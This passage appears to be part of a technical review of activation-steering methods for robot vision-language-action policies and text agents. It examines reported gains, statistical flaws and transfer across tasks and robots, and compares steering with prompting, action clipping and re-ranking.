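Some failures were wrong decisions, such as picking up butter instead of soup after the two had swapped places, and others were imprecise movements, such as a grasp that let the object slip. If steering mainly settles choices that a policy is undecided about, it should reduce wrong decisions much more than imprecise movements. The average gain was 24.9 points on the seven tasks with mostly wrong decisions and 19.1 points on the eight with mostly imprecise movements, but gains varied so widely within each group that this difference means little.

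### What the control runs show

Lei and colleagues compared several versions of the edit on the same 15 tasks.

| Edit to π0.5 | Average task success |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| Random direction | 44.0% |
| Worst token in each layer | 52.7% |
| All action tokens in the single best layer | 54.3% |
| Random token in each layer | 57.3% |
| Best token in each layer, all denoising steps | 59.3% |
| Best token in each layer, difference of means | 62.6% |
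| Best token in each layer, last denoising step only | 66.2% |

The random direction had no effect, so the improvement depends on the direction used. The choice of token matters less, since even the worst tokens gave an 8-point gain.

The classifier's higher average comes almost entirely from the milk task, where its direction reached 73% and the difference of means only 16%. Without that task, the two methods' averages are practically the same. Each method beats the other by a wide margin on some tasks. For example, the difference of means got a wine bottle onto a cabinet in 94% of rollouts, compared with 68% for the classifier. Other studies found that probe directions steer worse than differences of means, and these results don't settle which is better for a robot.

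Most of the rollouts this method needs go to tuning. For each task, Lei and colleagues tried five steering strengths with 20 rollouts each, and sometimes repeated this with the opposite sign. That took 100 to 200 rollouts, compared with 20 for the labels. They then ran 150 rollouts with the chosen setting, which removes most of the inflation that comes from reporting the best of several noisy results.

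They also selected the tasks, and all 15 had an unsteered success rate between roughly 10% and 85%. They left out LIBERO-PRO's changes to instructions and to the look of objects because π0.5 almost always failed or almost always succeeded on those. This is reasonable, since the method needs both successes and failures to learn from. But the 22-point gain therefore applies to tasks the policy sometimes completes without steering, and a robot facing a random mix of new situations would gain less.

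The method also worked on Cosmos Policy, the world-action model that responded well to Hong and colleagues' steering, but it had to be adapted. Cosmos Policy spreads each action chunk over 196 tokens, so editing one token would do little. Lei and colleagues edited all 196 in the last layer and trained the classifier on their average. With these changes, average success on eight tasks rose from 35.4% to 55.4%.

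They had also rescaled the activations before training that classifier, dividing each number by its standard deviation σ. The resulting weights w can be turned into a direction by either dividing or multiplying each weight by its σ. Suppose the weights are (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 10 and 0.1. Dividing gives (0.1, 10) and multiplying gives (10, 0.1), which are nearly perpendicular. Dividing worked better on five of the tasks and multiplying on the other three. They had no theoretical basis for predicting which would work better on a given task, so they chose by trial here too.

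### A sign chosen by trial

Lei and colleagues chose by experiment whether to add or subtract the classifier's vector v. They tried one sign first and switched to the other if success kept falling as the strength grew. Yet subtracting v should always steer towards success, because the classifier predicts failure and v therefore points towards failure.

Adding the vector pushes activations towards the failure side, yet it worked better than subtracting it in 6 of the 15 simulated tasks and in both real ones. Those six tasks gained 28.6 points on average, compared with 17.2 for the nine where subtracting worked better.

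They suggest that v encodes a factor that success requires in the right amount, so one task needs more of it and another less. This doesn't explain the sign by itself, because each task has its own classifiers. If a task's failed rollouts had too little of the factor, its classifier's vector would already point towards less of it, and subtracting the vector would add more.

A second possibility is that the policy compensates for what it perceives, as Jeong and colleagues suggested when a static probe moved their arm the wrong way. The failure label depends on the hand's position. Suppose the hand drifts right in failed rollouts and v encodes "too far right". Adding v would then make the policy correct more strongly to the left, so steering towards failure would produce success. Nobody has tested this on these tasks.

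A third, more deflating explanation is that the policy makes a consistent error in an altered scene, such as always closing the gripper a centimetre too far to one side. Any direction that moves the hand sideways could fix this with the right sign and strength. A random direction among 1,024 dimensions probably barely moves the hand, but a direction learned from real activations is much more likely to move it. The classifier would then have found a direction that moves the hand, and the trial runs would have found which sign corrects the error. One could check this by steering along the directions in which the activations vary most, with the same search over sign and strength. Lei and colleagues report only one random direction, and don't say whether they searched for its best sign and strength.

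In a two-dimensional plot of activations from the ketchup task, some activations from failed steered rollouts lay where only successful ones had been without steering. Steering left the success rate unchanged at 84.7%. Activations can therefore move into the successful region while the robot still fails. I would call v a direction that predicts failure and sometimes controls something useful.

Zhou and colleagues let the steering push switch between positive and negative during a rollout. For each task, they pick the autoencoder direction whose coefficient follows the most different patterns over time in successful and failed rollouts. At each decision, they calculate how several positive and negative pushes would change that pattern, and apply the one that should bring it closest to the pattern seen in successful rollouts. With 24 labelled rollouts per task, average success on nine two-armed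 tasks rose from 69.0% to 77.7%. Doubling the number of labelled rollouts didn't help further. A fixed positive push did almost as well, so changing sign accounts for little of the gain on these tasks.

### COAST: a filter built from variances

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (May 2026), Miao, Kim and colleagues also use successes and failures, but they multiply the activation by a matrix instead of adding a vector. They build this matrix from *conceptors*, matrices that keep the directions in which a set of activations varies a lot and shrink the others.

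For a direction with variance λ, a conceptor applies the weight

λ / (λ + 1/a²)

where a is the *aperture*, a setting that determines how much variance a direction needs in order to pass. Suppose that activations along one direction have a variance of 9 in successful rollouts and 1 in failed ones. With an aperture of 1, the success conceptor gives this direction a weight of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90, and the failure conceptor gives it 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50.

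Miao and colleagues then combine the two as "success AND NOT failure". NOT replaces a weight p with 1 − p, so the failure weight of 0.50 stays at 0.50. AND combines two weights p and q into

1 / (1/p + 1/q − 1)

which gives 1 / (1.11 + 2 − 1) ≈ 0.47. The table shows how the result depends on the two variances.

| Variance in successes | Variance in failures | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.47 |
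| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.09 |

Steering preserves activations most along the direction in which they vary mainly in successful rollouts. The actual calculation uses full matrices because the main directions of variation may differ between successful and failed rollouts.

The last step is a gate that mixes the filtered activation with the original:

h ← (1 − β) · h + β · C · h

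Here C is the combined conceptor and β is the steering strength. With β = 0.1, the gate multiplies the first direction in the table by 0.947 and the last by 0.909. Every weight is below 1, so the gate shrinks every direction, but it shrinks the successful ones less.

Miao and colleagues apply the gate at one layer of the action expert. The "global" version uses the same gate at every denoising step. Other versions use a separate gate for each step, or leave out the failures and use only the success conceptor.

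COAST also ignores the difference in means between successes and failures, because Miao and colleagues subtract each set's average from its activations before computing the variances. If successes average 10 along some direction and failures average 0, but both vary equally, the conceptors don't distinguish the two sets along that direction.

### COAST's results

The comparison covers four policies and three simulated benchmarks. MetaWorld has short table-top tasks, RoboCasa has kitchens whose layout and objects change in every rollout, and LIBERO-10 has the ten long LIBERO tasks. GR00T N1.5 is a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, and Diffusion Policy is a smaller policy without a language model. The autoencoder column uses Khan and colleagues' method of steering along the average difference in an autoencoder's coefficients.

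| Policy and benchmark | No steering | Difference of means | Autoencoder | COAST, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 62% | 71% | 76% | 84% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69% | 79% | 77% | 94% |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 71% | 71% | 79% | 82% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 42% | 45% |

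COAST comes first in every row. On LIBERO-10, separate gates for each denoising step brought π0.5's success rate to 80%, compared with 63% for the success conceptor alone.

Suppressing failure may help even on tasks that a policy has failed in every trial. Miao and colleagues used only the NOT-failure part of the gate on four MetaWorld tasks that π0-FAST had failed 16 times out of 16. With the best setting, the policy turned a dial in 38% of rollouts, and success rates on two other tasks reached 12% and 6%. This is a partial exception to the rule that steering towards success requires successful rollouts, although 16 failures out of 16 are compatible with a true success rate of up to 17% without steering.

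*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* tested π0.5 on a real arm, which had to open a drawer, close a microwave and put a toy duck in a cabinet. The conference abstract reports average gains of about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on the robot. With 15 trials per task, a gain of 40 points over all three tasks is unlikely to be luck, but the success rates for single tasks are very uncertain. For example, the arm closed the microwave in 7 of 15 trials with COAST (46%, 95% interval 21% to 73%).

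### How much of the gain is real

Miao and colleagues state that they chose their settings on 15 rollouts per task and measured success on 30 new ones. Their numbers don't fit this description. On LIBERO-10, the unsteered success rates for π0.5 exactly match those from the 15 rollouts used for fitting on all ten tasks. All 30 of COAST's success rates for the same model are whole multiples of 1/15, although about half should be odd multiples of 1/30 if each came from 30 rollouts. In an ablation on GR00T N1.5, they report COAST's main results again and describe them as the best of a sweep with 15 rollouts per setting.

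If the main results are also the best of a sweep, they are too high. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the sweep covered two layers, five apertures and three strengths, or 30 settings for each version of COAST. If steering did nothing and the policy's true success rate on a task was 43%, the best of 30 independent sets of 15 rollouts would still have a success rate of about 69% on average. The inflation is smaller if all settings start from the same scenes, because their results are then correlated.

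The alternatives were tested at only four strengths each, so they had less room for such luck. This gives COAST an unfair advantage, though probably one too small to explain its 29-point lead over the difference of means on LIBERO-10. It could easily explain all of COAST's 3-point lead over the autoencoder on π0-FAST in MetaWorld.

Random gates are a better control. They shrink the activations by the same amounts as COAST but along random directions. On 26 MetaWorld tasks, COAST raised π0.5's success by 22 points and random gates lowered it by 3, so the directions matter. But on the ten tasks that Miao and colleagues list individually, average success was 36% without steering, 61% with random gates and 79% with COAST. More than half of the apparent gain therefore also appeared with random gates, which contain no information about success. Most of these tasks had low success rates without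 steering, some of them probably because of bad luck in the first 15 rollouts.

Miao and colleagues also stopped training early on two of the three benchmarks, LIBERO and MetaWorld, because fully trained models succeed too often on them to supply failures. They trained π0.5 for 2,000 of 30,000 steps on LIBERO and 5,000 of 30,000 on MetaWorld. Khayatan and colleagues measured 96% success on LIBERO-10 for an unsteered π0.5. Steering thus gave partly trained policies some of the improvement that more training brings. The RoboCasa results are more relevant to a robot in use, because those policies had finished training. Their gains of 13 to 16 points are smaller than those of π0.5 on the other two benchmarks.

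Some of the gates were built from very little data. On the task of putting two mugs on two plates, π0.5 succeeded once in 15 rollouts, and the gate built from that single success raised the success rate from 7% to 60%. That task didn't meet the minimum of three successes that Miao and colleagues describe for building a gate.

Zhou and colleagues provide the only outside test of COAST, using the version without failures and 200 rollouts per simulated task. π0.5's average success went from 69.0% to 68.4% on one benchmark and from 62.3% to 65.3% on another, both within the margin of error. On three real tasks, average success fell from 31.1% to 21.1%, and the steered robot never correctly pushed a cube that it had pushed correctly in 20% of unsteered trials. Zhou and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and the version they tested was COAST's weakest on LIBERO-10. Still, that version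 gained 20 points on LIBERO-10 in Miao and colleagues' own tests, and a gain of that size should have been easy to see.

### One direction or several

Miao and colleagues argue that COAST leads because success depends on several directions at once, which a single vector cannot capture. After the AND-NOT step, about 1% of the action expert's 1,024 dimensions, or roughly ten directions, keep a substantial weight. On the 26 MetaWorld tasks, steering with a difference-of-means vector gained 10 points, about half as much as COAST.

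This comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of directions, because the two edits also differ in other ways. The single vector is added to the activations and comes from differences in averages, while COAST multiplies them by a matrix built from differences in variance. A cleaner test would keep only the strongest one, two or five directions of COAST's matrix and measure how much of the gain remained. The single vector did better than COAST on two of the ten listed tasks, pulling a lever (80% against 60%) and inserting a peg (53% against 47%), although the paper's text says it never did.

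Zhou and colleagues varied the number of autoencoder directions they steered. Success was 69.0% without steering, 77.7% with one direction, 79.6% with two and 80.0% with four. The extra directions may help a little, but the difference between one and four is smaller than the margin of error, and steering one direction produced most of the improvement. RoboIRS also gained over 20 points with one vector per layer, though it steered 18 layers at once. Success may well involve several directions, but steering a single good one seems to achieve much of the improvement.

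The studies also differ on where to steer. Miao and colleagues suspect that the action expert is the bottleneck because it fails to use what the backbone has computed, and they edit only the expert. Zhou and colleagues tried their method in both places. On the real robot, steering the backbone raised success from 31.1% to 52.2%, while steering the expert raised it only to 33.3%. This counts against the idea that only the expert is worth editing, but it doesn't show that the backbone is better for every method, since RoboIRS did well in the expert.

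### Agents that act by writing commands

Language-model agents can also learn from their own successes and failures in this way. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) steered agents in ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation. The agent reads a description of the room and writes commands such as "go to desk 1" or "open drawer 2".

Zhao and colleagues let the agent attempt each training task 16 times and stored its activations to make two kinds of comparison. The first is between whole successful attempts and failed ones. The second is between steps within a single failed attempt, where useful commands are compared with those that repeated the previous command or triggered an error message. This second comparison can be used even for tasks the agent has never completed.

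For a new task, the method retrieves the eight most similar past tasks and computes the main direction along which good and bad activations differ. It adds a vector in this direction to three middle-to-late layers as the agent writes, using the largest strength that keeps the next-word probabilities within a set distance of the unsteered ones.

| Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
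| No memory | 39.55% |
| One fixed vector for all tasks (CAA) | 47.01% |
| Vector built from similar past tasks | 56.72% |
| Written workflows in the prompt | 62.69% |
| Workflows and vector together | 66.42% |

The percentages come from 134 test tasks, so the margin of error for a comparison is about 12 points. The gain over no memory is larger than that. With the vector added to written workflows, the model solved only five more tasks, which could be chance, but two smaller models gained 6 and 8 points from the same combination. Retrieval also seems to help, since vectors built from similar tasks beat fixed ones on ALFWorld with all three models. In a simulated science laboratory, though, the vector alone made hardly any difference.

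One example suggests what the vector changes. The agent had to put two CDs in a safe but could carry only one at a time. With a written workflow, it tried to pick up the second CD, ignored the failure, and then repeatedly tried to put away a CD it wasn't holding. The steered agent put the first CD in the safe and went back for the other. ALFWorld rejects impossible commands, so a bad step there only wastes a turn, whereas a robot's mistake may be irreversible.

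Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation that the vector stays the same from the first command to the last. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* instead steers only after a failure. Its robot can act at once or write out its reasoning first, and the steering vector makes it reason first. In simulation, the strongest steering triggered reasoning every time, while random vectors did so in at most 3% of cases.

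On a real robot, the success rate rose from 37.2% (16 of 43 trials) to 74.4% (32 of 43) with steering. The higher figure includes the 16 trials that succeeded without help, so 16 of the 27 trials that an operator had judged to be failing succeeded after steering. Some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt without steering. Restarting the robot from the same spot without steering would show how many.

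## Whether a direction carries over to new tasks and scenes

Most of these methods find a new direction for each task. Zhou and colleagues use one autoencoder for all their tasks but pick a separate direction for each, and RoboIRS and COAST also need labelled rollouts of the task they steer. A direction that carried over to other tasks would make those rollouts unnecessary, and could even help on a task the robot has never completed.

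Changes in setting range from starting a mug 2 cm further left to using a different robot. The table lists the main kinds in rough order of difficulty.

| What changes | Example | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | The mug starts a little further left | Khayatan and colleagues |
| Scene, with the same instruction | The background changes, or two objects swap places | Lei and colleagues |
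| Task, of the same kind | The robot moves a carton instead of a mug | Khayatan and colleagues, Miao and colleagues, Hong and colleagues |
| Kind of task | The robot turns on a stove instead of moving an object | Khayatan and colleagues, Miao and colleagues |
| Robot or model | Another arm, or another network | None of these groups |

A setting can also be new to the steering method but familiar to the policy. The versions of π0.5 and SmolVLA that Khayatan and colleagues steered had already been trained on LIBERO, so a new task was new only to the steering method, DiMaS. Lei and colleagues' altered scenes were also new to the policy, which is closer to the conditions a robot encounters in use.

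### Four tests of DiMaS

Khayatan and colleagues computed DiMaS's map from one set of rollouts and applied it to another, in four ways:

- They used some starting arrangements of a single task, then steered the robot from that task's other arrangements.
- They pooled all the tasks in a suite, and again steered from arrangements they had left out.
- They left out whole tasks and steered the robot on those.
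- They computed the map in one suite and steered in a different one.

These tests used LIBERO's object, layout and goal suites, and slowing the robot down worked in almost all the tests. In the object and layout suites, both models slowed significantly (p < 0.01) in all four tests. In the goal suite, SmolVLA with a map from a single task (p = 0.09) and π0.5 with a map from another suite (p = 0.032) missed that threshold, but their average speed still fell.

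Speeding the robot up carried over less well. π0.5 moved faster on average in every test, but the change was far from significant in the layout suite (p = 0.494) and the goal suite (p = 0.567) when the map came from another suite. SmolVLA sped up reliably in only some of the tests.

Reducing vertical displacement worked on new tasks in the object and layout suites, and a map from another suite also worked in the layout suite. In the goal suite, the change was always in the right direction but only sometimes significant. Increasing vertical displacement was the weakest of the four edits and produced few significant results even on familiar tasks.

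These p-values are a poor measure of how much control is lost, because they depend on the number of rollouts as well as the effect size. Doubling the rollouts with the same average change would lower p = 0.032 to roughly 0.002. The pattern across features is more informative. The edits that worked best on familiar tasks also carried over best.

The effect was more consistent when the map was learned from pooled tasks than from one task. Khayatan and colleagues think this is because a single task covers only a narrow range of activations, so the map picks up details of that task. For example, if the robot always moves fast over the left half of the table, a "speed" map from that task partly encodes "left". Ten tasks with different layouts would weaken the link between speed and position. But a single task also supplies fewer activations, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably contributed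 to the weak goal-suite result. Taking the same number of activations from one task and from ten would separate the two explanations.

The object and layout suites also contain only one kind of task, picking something up and placing it, so moving a map between them tests a new task of the same kind. Only the goal suite includes other kinds, such as pushing an object or operating a stove, so the evidence on different kinds of task comes from that suite alone. There, slowing down seems to have carried over, but speeding up may not have.

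DiMaS isn't a fixed direction. Khayatan and colleagues didn't run a fixed vector through the same four tests, so it is unknown whether one would carry over as far.

### One vector that helped and one that did not

Lei and colleagues moved a RoboIRS vector between two altered versions of the same task, and did this for two tasks.

In one task, π0.5 had to put a bowl on a plate. A steering vector learned in a version with a changed background raised success from 62% to 86% in a version with the objects in new positions. The vector learned in the rearranged version itself hadn't helped there, with 70.0% success before steering and 66.7% after.

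A borrowed vector can work better than a task's own if the classifier trained on that task's data is poor, which seems to have happened here. Lei and colleagues score each classifier by the chance that it rates a random failure moment as more failure-like than a random success moment, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers for the rearranged version scored 0.70, against an average of 0.90 across all tasks. Steering with the difference of means from the same rollouts raised success in that version to 85.3%, so the rollouts did contain a useful direction that the classifiers missed.

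In the other task, π0.5 had to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket. The vector came from a version of the task in which objects had swapped places, where it had raised success from 39.3% to 90.0%. In a version with a changed background, success with this vector was 46%, compared with an average of 59.3% without steering and 71.3% with a vector from that version.

Lei and colleagues ran these transfers on a single random seed, which probably means 50 rollouts. If so, the bowl's gain of 24 points has a margin of error of about 17 points and is unlikely to be luck. The soup's loss of 13 points has a margin of about 16, so the borrowed vector may have done no harm, but it clearly did worse than the version's own vector.

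They argue that a direction carries over when the robot fails for the same reason in both versions of a task. In both bowl versions, the robot usually grasped the bowl imprecisely. But in the soup task, it mistook butter for soup when the objects had swapped places, and salad dressing for soup when the background had changed.

This is plausible, but it rests on two cases that the researchers explained after seeing the results. The bowl vector corrected a movement and the soup vector corrected a choice of object, so directions for movements might carry over better. The objects' positions could also explain the soup result. After the swap, a policy that moves the hand to the soup's usual place reaches the wrong item. A vector that pushes the hand away from that place would fix this, but it would hurt performance in a scene where the soup hasn't moved.

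Lei and colleagues don't report whether they searched again for the best sign and strength after transferring a vector. If they did, the transfer avoided the need for new labelled rollouts, but not for the much larger number of rollouts used in that search.

### COAST and shared failures

Miao and colleagues tested the same idea on many more pairs of tasks. They fitted a COAST gate on a source task and applied it to a different target task in the same benchmark. With π0.5, ten LIBERO tasks give 90 pairs and seven RoboCasa tasks give 42.

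COAST suppresses the directions in which failures vary, so a gate should help on another task if that task's failures vary in the same directions. Miao and colleagues measure this overlap by multiplying the source's and target's failure conceptors and dividing by the source's product with itself. Suppose the source's failures have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 along two directions, and the target's have 0.8 and 0.2. The overlap is

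(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.90

If the target's weights were 0.2 and 0.8 instead, it would be 0.32.

Pairs with more overlap between failures tended to gain more from the borrowed gate. The correlation was 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa, so overlap accounts for 9% and 24% of the variation in gains. Overlap between successes had no clear relation to the gain, with correlations below 0.13 in absolute value.

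Miao and colleagues report that both failure correlations are statistically significant (p < 0.005). They appear to have calculated the p-values as if every pair were independent, but each task appears in many pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The overlap measure is also high for any target whose failures vary widely in every direction, whatever the source. If such tasks are also easier to improve, a correlation would appear without any shared cause of failure. Comparing different sources for the same target would remove this problem.

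Miao and colleagues write in their abstract that failures share much of their structure across tasks and that successes are largely specific to each task. This is incompatible with the plot they use to support it, where successes from different tasks cluster together and failures spread into separate regions that overlap to varying degrees.

If the plot is right, the missing correlation for successes doesn't show that tasks have little in common when they succeed. If the overlap between successes were 0.9 for every pair, it couldn't predict which pairs gain more, because it would never vary. The results support only the claim that failures overlap more for some pairs than for others, and that a gate carries over somewhat better for those pairs.

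### Gains that exceed 100% success

Miao and colleagues conclude that gates borrowed from other tasks keep most of the benefit of a task's own gate and sometimes exceed it. Their table lists only the two best results for each target, which makes transfer look better than it is. Each LIBERO target had nine possible sources and at least two versions of the gate, so at least 18 combinations. If none of them had any effect, the best success rate among 18 independent sets of 15 rollouts would still exceed the true rate by about 20 percentage points on average.

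The table must also be wrong to describe the listed gains as improvements over the target's unsteered success rate. For 8 of the 17 targets, adding the best gain to the unsteered rate in the paper's main results gives a success rate above 100%.

| Target | Source of the gate | Listed gain (points) | Target's unsteered rate plus gain | Source's unsteered rate plus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese and butter in basket | Mug in microwave | 80 | 140% | 93% |
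| Soup and cheese in basket | Two moka pots on stove | 67 | 147% | 87% |
| Open a drawer | Set up a coffee mug | 60 | 113% | 73% |

The most likely explanation is that Miao and colleagues subtracted the source's unsteered rate instead of the target's. Adding the source's rate back gives a possible success rate for each of the 17 targets. Subtracting the source's rate would also explain why the coffee task, which has the lowest unsteered rate in RoboCasa, appears to be the best source for five of the six other tasks there.

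With that correction, the best borrowed gate improved success by an average of 29 points on LIBERO, compared with 39 for a task's own gate. On RoboCasa, the averages were 11 and 18 points. The borrowed gate's gain on LIBERO is somewhat larger than picking the best of 18 would produce by luck, but its gain on RoboCasa is smaller than luck alone could produce. If the correlations used the same gains, they need recalculating too.

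Four of the 17 second-best results are listed as lowering success, by 6 to 20 points. The same error probably affects these figures, since one of them would take the coffee task from 13% to below zero. After the correction, all four become gains, but even the best borrowed gate for turning on a kettle lowers success slightly, from 33% to 27%. The results that the table leaves out are presumably worse than those it lists.

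### Whether a shared cause of failure is enough

The RoboIRS and COAST results suggest that a direction found on one task will help more on another when both tasks fail in the same way. WA-LQR's gains on new tasks are consistent with this, because Hong and colleagues chose tasks whose activations resembled those of the original. But none of these results shows that a shared cause of failure is enough for a direction to transfer, and nobody has yet used a shared cause to predict a transfer before testing it.

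In a fair test, someone would label the main cause of failure in each of Lei and colleagues' 15 simulated tasks without seeing any transfer results. The researchers would then try each task's vector on the other 14 tasks. At 50 rollouts for each of the 210 pairs, this would take 10,500 rollouts, which is feasible in simulation.

Even if the hypothesis holds, reusing a direction from another task still requires rollouts on the new one, because someone has to watch the robot fail to know why it fails. Reuse would be most useful for tasks with plenty of failures and no successes, where RoboIRS can't train its classifier.

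Object positions may limit transfer even when the cause is the same. Grant and colleagues point out that objects usually appear in the same places in the training data, so steering along a single learned direction can't show whether it means "towards the bowl" or "towards where the bowl stood". Small changes in starting position barely help to distinguish the two. In an extreme case, Swann and colleagues found memorised directions that were each tied to a few recordings at most.

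The problem may be worse in some models than in others. When Grant and colleagues copied activations between tasks, GR00T N1.5 followed the recorded task 57.0% of the time, while π0.5 almost always did. They also describe a more encouraging result by Li, who blended π0's average text activations from two tasks and got the robot to chain the two behaviours into a new task.

### A different robot

Several groups have applied a method to another robot or model, but computed new directions each time. Jin and colleagues chose new value vectors for Mobile ALOHA, and Lei and colleagues trained new classifiers for Cosmos Policy. Khayatan and colleagues leave new robot bodies to future work.

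A steering vector from one model often has the wrong number of dimensions for another. π0.5's action expert represents each token with 1,024 numbers and GR00T N1.5's action head uses 1,536, so moving a direction from one to the other would require some learned translation. Khan and colleagues came closest to transferring a direction between models when they reused a Llama autoencoder in Magma, but they still computed the steering direction from Magma's own activations.

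When one model controls two robots, the same steering vector can be added for either, but it may not have the same effect on both. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) reports little evidence that vision-language-action models can do tasks on an unfamiliar body without further training. It describes several ways to make this easier, which have different implications for steering. Some models output hand movements, which separate software converts into joint angles for the particular arm. A direction that lowers the hand could then work on both arms. Other models have a separate action decoder for each robot. A direction in the shared part of such a network might carry over, but one inside a decoder would not apply to the other robot's decoder.

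Testing whether a direction carries over between robot arms looks practical. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) moved an unsteered policy that outputs hand poses from a six-joint UR3 arm to a seven-joint Flexiv arm. Average success over six tasks was 63.9% on the UR3 and 62.2% on the Flexiv. A first test could fit a direction for lift height on the UR3 and apply it at the same strength on the Flexiv. Because the unsteered policy does about equally well on both arms, a large difference under steering would be hard to attribute to the change of arm alone. This would be an easy case, because both robots have a single arm and no external camera shows how they differ. A robot with two arms or a different kind of hand would be a much harder test.

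## How steering compares with prompting, output limits and retraining

Activation steering requires access to a model's internals and usually labelled rollouts of each task. Whether it is worth the effort depends on how well simpler methods work, such as rewording the instruction, capping the arm's movements, generating several motions and picking one, or training the policy a little more. Some steering studies ran these alternatives as baselines, but rarely tuned them as much as the steering method.

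### Prompting

Rewording the instruction takes the least effort. When Buurmeijer and colleagues tried it on π0.5, it hardly changed how high the robot lifted things, perhaps because demonstrations rarely come with instructions about height. The results for grasps and objects were mixed.

| Preferred outcome | Original instruction | Reworded instruction | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by the base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
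| Mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Banana, not fork | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Glass bowl, not plastic | 48% | 62% | 100% |

Only the gain for the mug, 32 percentage points with a margin of error of about 17, is clearly more than chance. The other three changes were 12 to 14 points and within their margins of error, so the drop for the banana is weak evidence that rewording backfired.

The controller did better than prompting on all four tests, but it also had an advantage. Its observers were trained on 50 rollouts, whereas the prompting result on the bottle test is the better of only two prompts.

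Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, searched systematically for good prompts. They had a vision-language model describe videos of π0.5 at work, then trained a smaller model on these descriptions to give the robot a new instruction each time it re-planned. Another language model wrote 16 variants of each instruction sequence, changing verbs and object names. They ran the variants, kept those that raised task success the most, and trained the instructing model on them.

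The reported improvements are 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm in the settings used for training. The search on the robot was essential, because a version trained only on the video descriptions did worse than the original instruction in unfamiliar settings, even though its instructions described the task sensibly.

A second model predicts from the first camera image whether new instructions will help, and the robot keeps the original instruction unless the prediction exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using test cases where new instructions lowered success. With 20 such cases and an accepted risk of 10%, they use the second-highest prediction as the threshold. If new instructions would lower success in a new case, the robot then has at most a 10% chance of using them. This holds only if the new case comes from the same distribution as the test cases, so it doesn't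 cover a very different kitchen.

The experiments compare learned prompts with the original instruction, fixed rewordings and fine-tuning, so they don't show whether learned prompts would beat activation steering. Prompting fails if the policy doesn't respond to instructions or lacks the required skill, as when a pick-and-place robot is told to pour from a cup.

### Limits on the output

*Action clipping* changes a command after the policy has produced it. If a robot may lift a mug at most 10 cm and has already lifted it 9.5 cm, clipping reduces a 2 cm lift command to 0.5 cm.

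In Buurmeijer and colleagues' tests, clipping did well on both lift limits. Only the lower limit needed tuning, because the arm can rise only a little in one control step and a late correction doesn't reach the required height in time. A 4 cm margin made the correction start early enough.

Activation steering is hard to justify for lift height alone, because clipping needs no labelled rollouts or access to the network, and it acts on the height itself instead of a probe's estimate of it.

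Clipping a robot's movement commands can limit the height of its arm, because height follows directly from the arm's movements, but it can't specify that the robot should hold a mug by its handle. The grasp also depends on the mug's position and orientation, so the same downward movement can end at the handle in one scene and at the rim in another.

A separate vision system could locate the handle, and a rule could stop the gripper from closing anywhere else. The rule would prevent a bad grasp, but something would still have to plan the approach to the handle. Steering leaves that planning to the policy, which can already grasp a handle and sometimes does.

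### Generating several motions and choosing one

A flow-matching policy produces different action chunks from different starting noise. Buurmeijer and colleagues tried *rejection sampling* on the lift limits, which means generating several chunks and executing one that meets the limit, or the one closest to meeting it if none does.

As mentioned earlier, it satisfied the limits in fewer than 10% of rollouts even with 100 candidates. If a share p of the policy's chunks meets the limit, the chance of finding at least one among K is

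1 − (1 − p)^K

If each candidate chunk has a 0.1% chance of being suitable, the chance of finding at least one among 100 candidates is only about 10%, and a lift may require several suitable chunks in a row. Generating 100 candidates also increased the median computing time by 583%, while the controller increased it by about 1%.

*Re-ranking* scores the candidates by how likely they are to lead to success. Lei and colleagues compared it with RoboIRS on the 15 altered LIBERO tasks, using a linear classifier to score 16 candidates.

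| Method | Average task success | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44.4% | 134 ms |
| Gradient guidance | 43.6% | 138 ms |
| Re-ranking | 58.6% | 1,075 ms |
| Difference of means | 62.6% | 136 ms |
| RoboIRS | 66.2% | 136 ms |

Re-ranking had a higher success rate than RoboIRS on 7 of the 15 tasks, by an average of 9.7 percentage points. RoboIRS did better on the other 8, by an average of 22.7 points. Two tasks account for almost all of its overall lead. RoboIRS got the milk into the basket in 73% of rollouts, compared with 32% for re-ranking. When objects had swapped places, it got the soup into the basket in 90%, compared with 31%. Over the remaining 13 tasks, RoboIRS averaged 63.8% and re-ranking averaged 62.8%.

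Lei and colleagues also tuned re-ranking less than RoboIRS. They chose between 8 and 16 candidates once for all tasks, but tuned RoboIRS's strength for each task and sometimes its sign too. Based on success rates alone, the case for steering over re-ranking is fairly weak.

Speed is the better argument for steering. Re-ranking took about eight times as long, and a real arm would have to wait a second for each new chunk. Some of this delay may be avoidable, since Buurmeijer and colleagues generated five candidates in 16% more time than one by sharing the processing of the images and instruction among them. It is unknown how well re-ranking would work with five candidates.

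*Gradient guidance* changes the action chunk while the policy is still generating it. Lei and colleagues trained a classifier to predict success from the backbone's activations and the chunk. At each denoising step, they nudged the chunk in the direction that would most increase the predicted success.

Gradient guidance from the classifier didn't help. Lei and colleagues found that the classifier relied mainly on the scene, so its prediction barely changed with the actions and gave little guidance. This can't be the full explanation, because a classifier that saw only the actions did no better (43.5%). Perhaps the same action is right in one scene and wrong in another, and a few rollouts per task are too few to learn which. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well gradient guidance would work with a better classifier.

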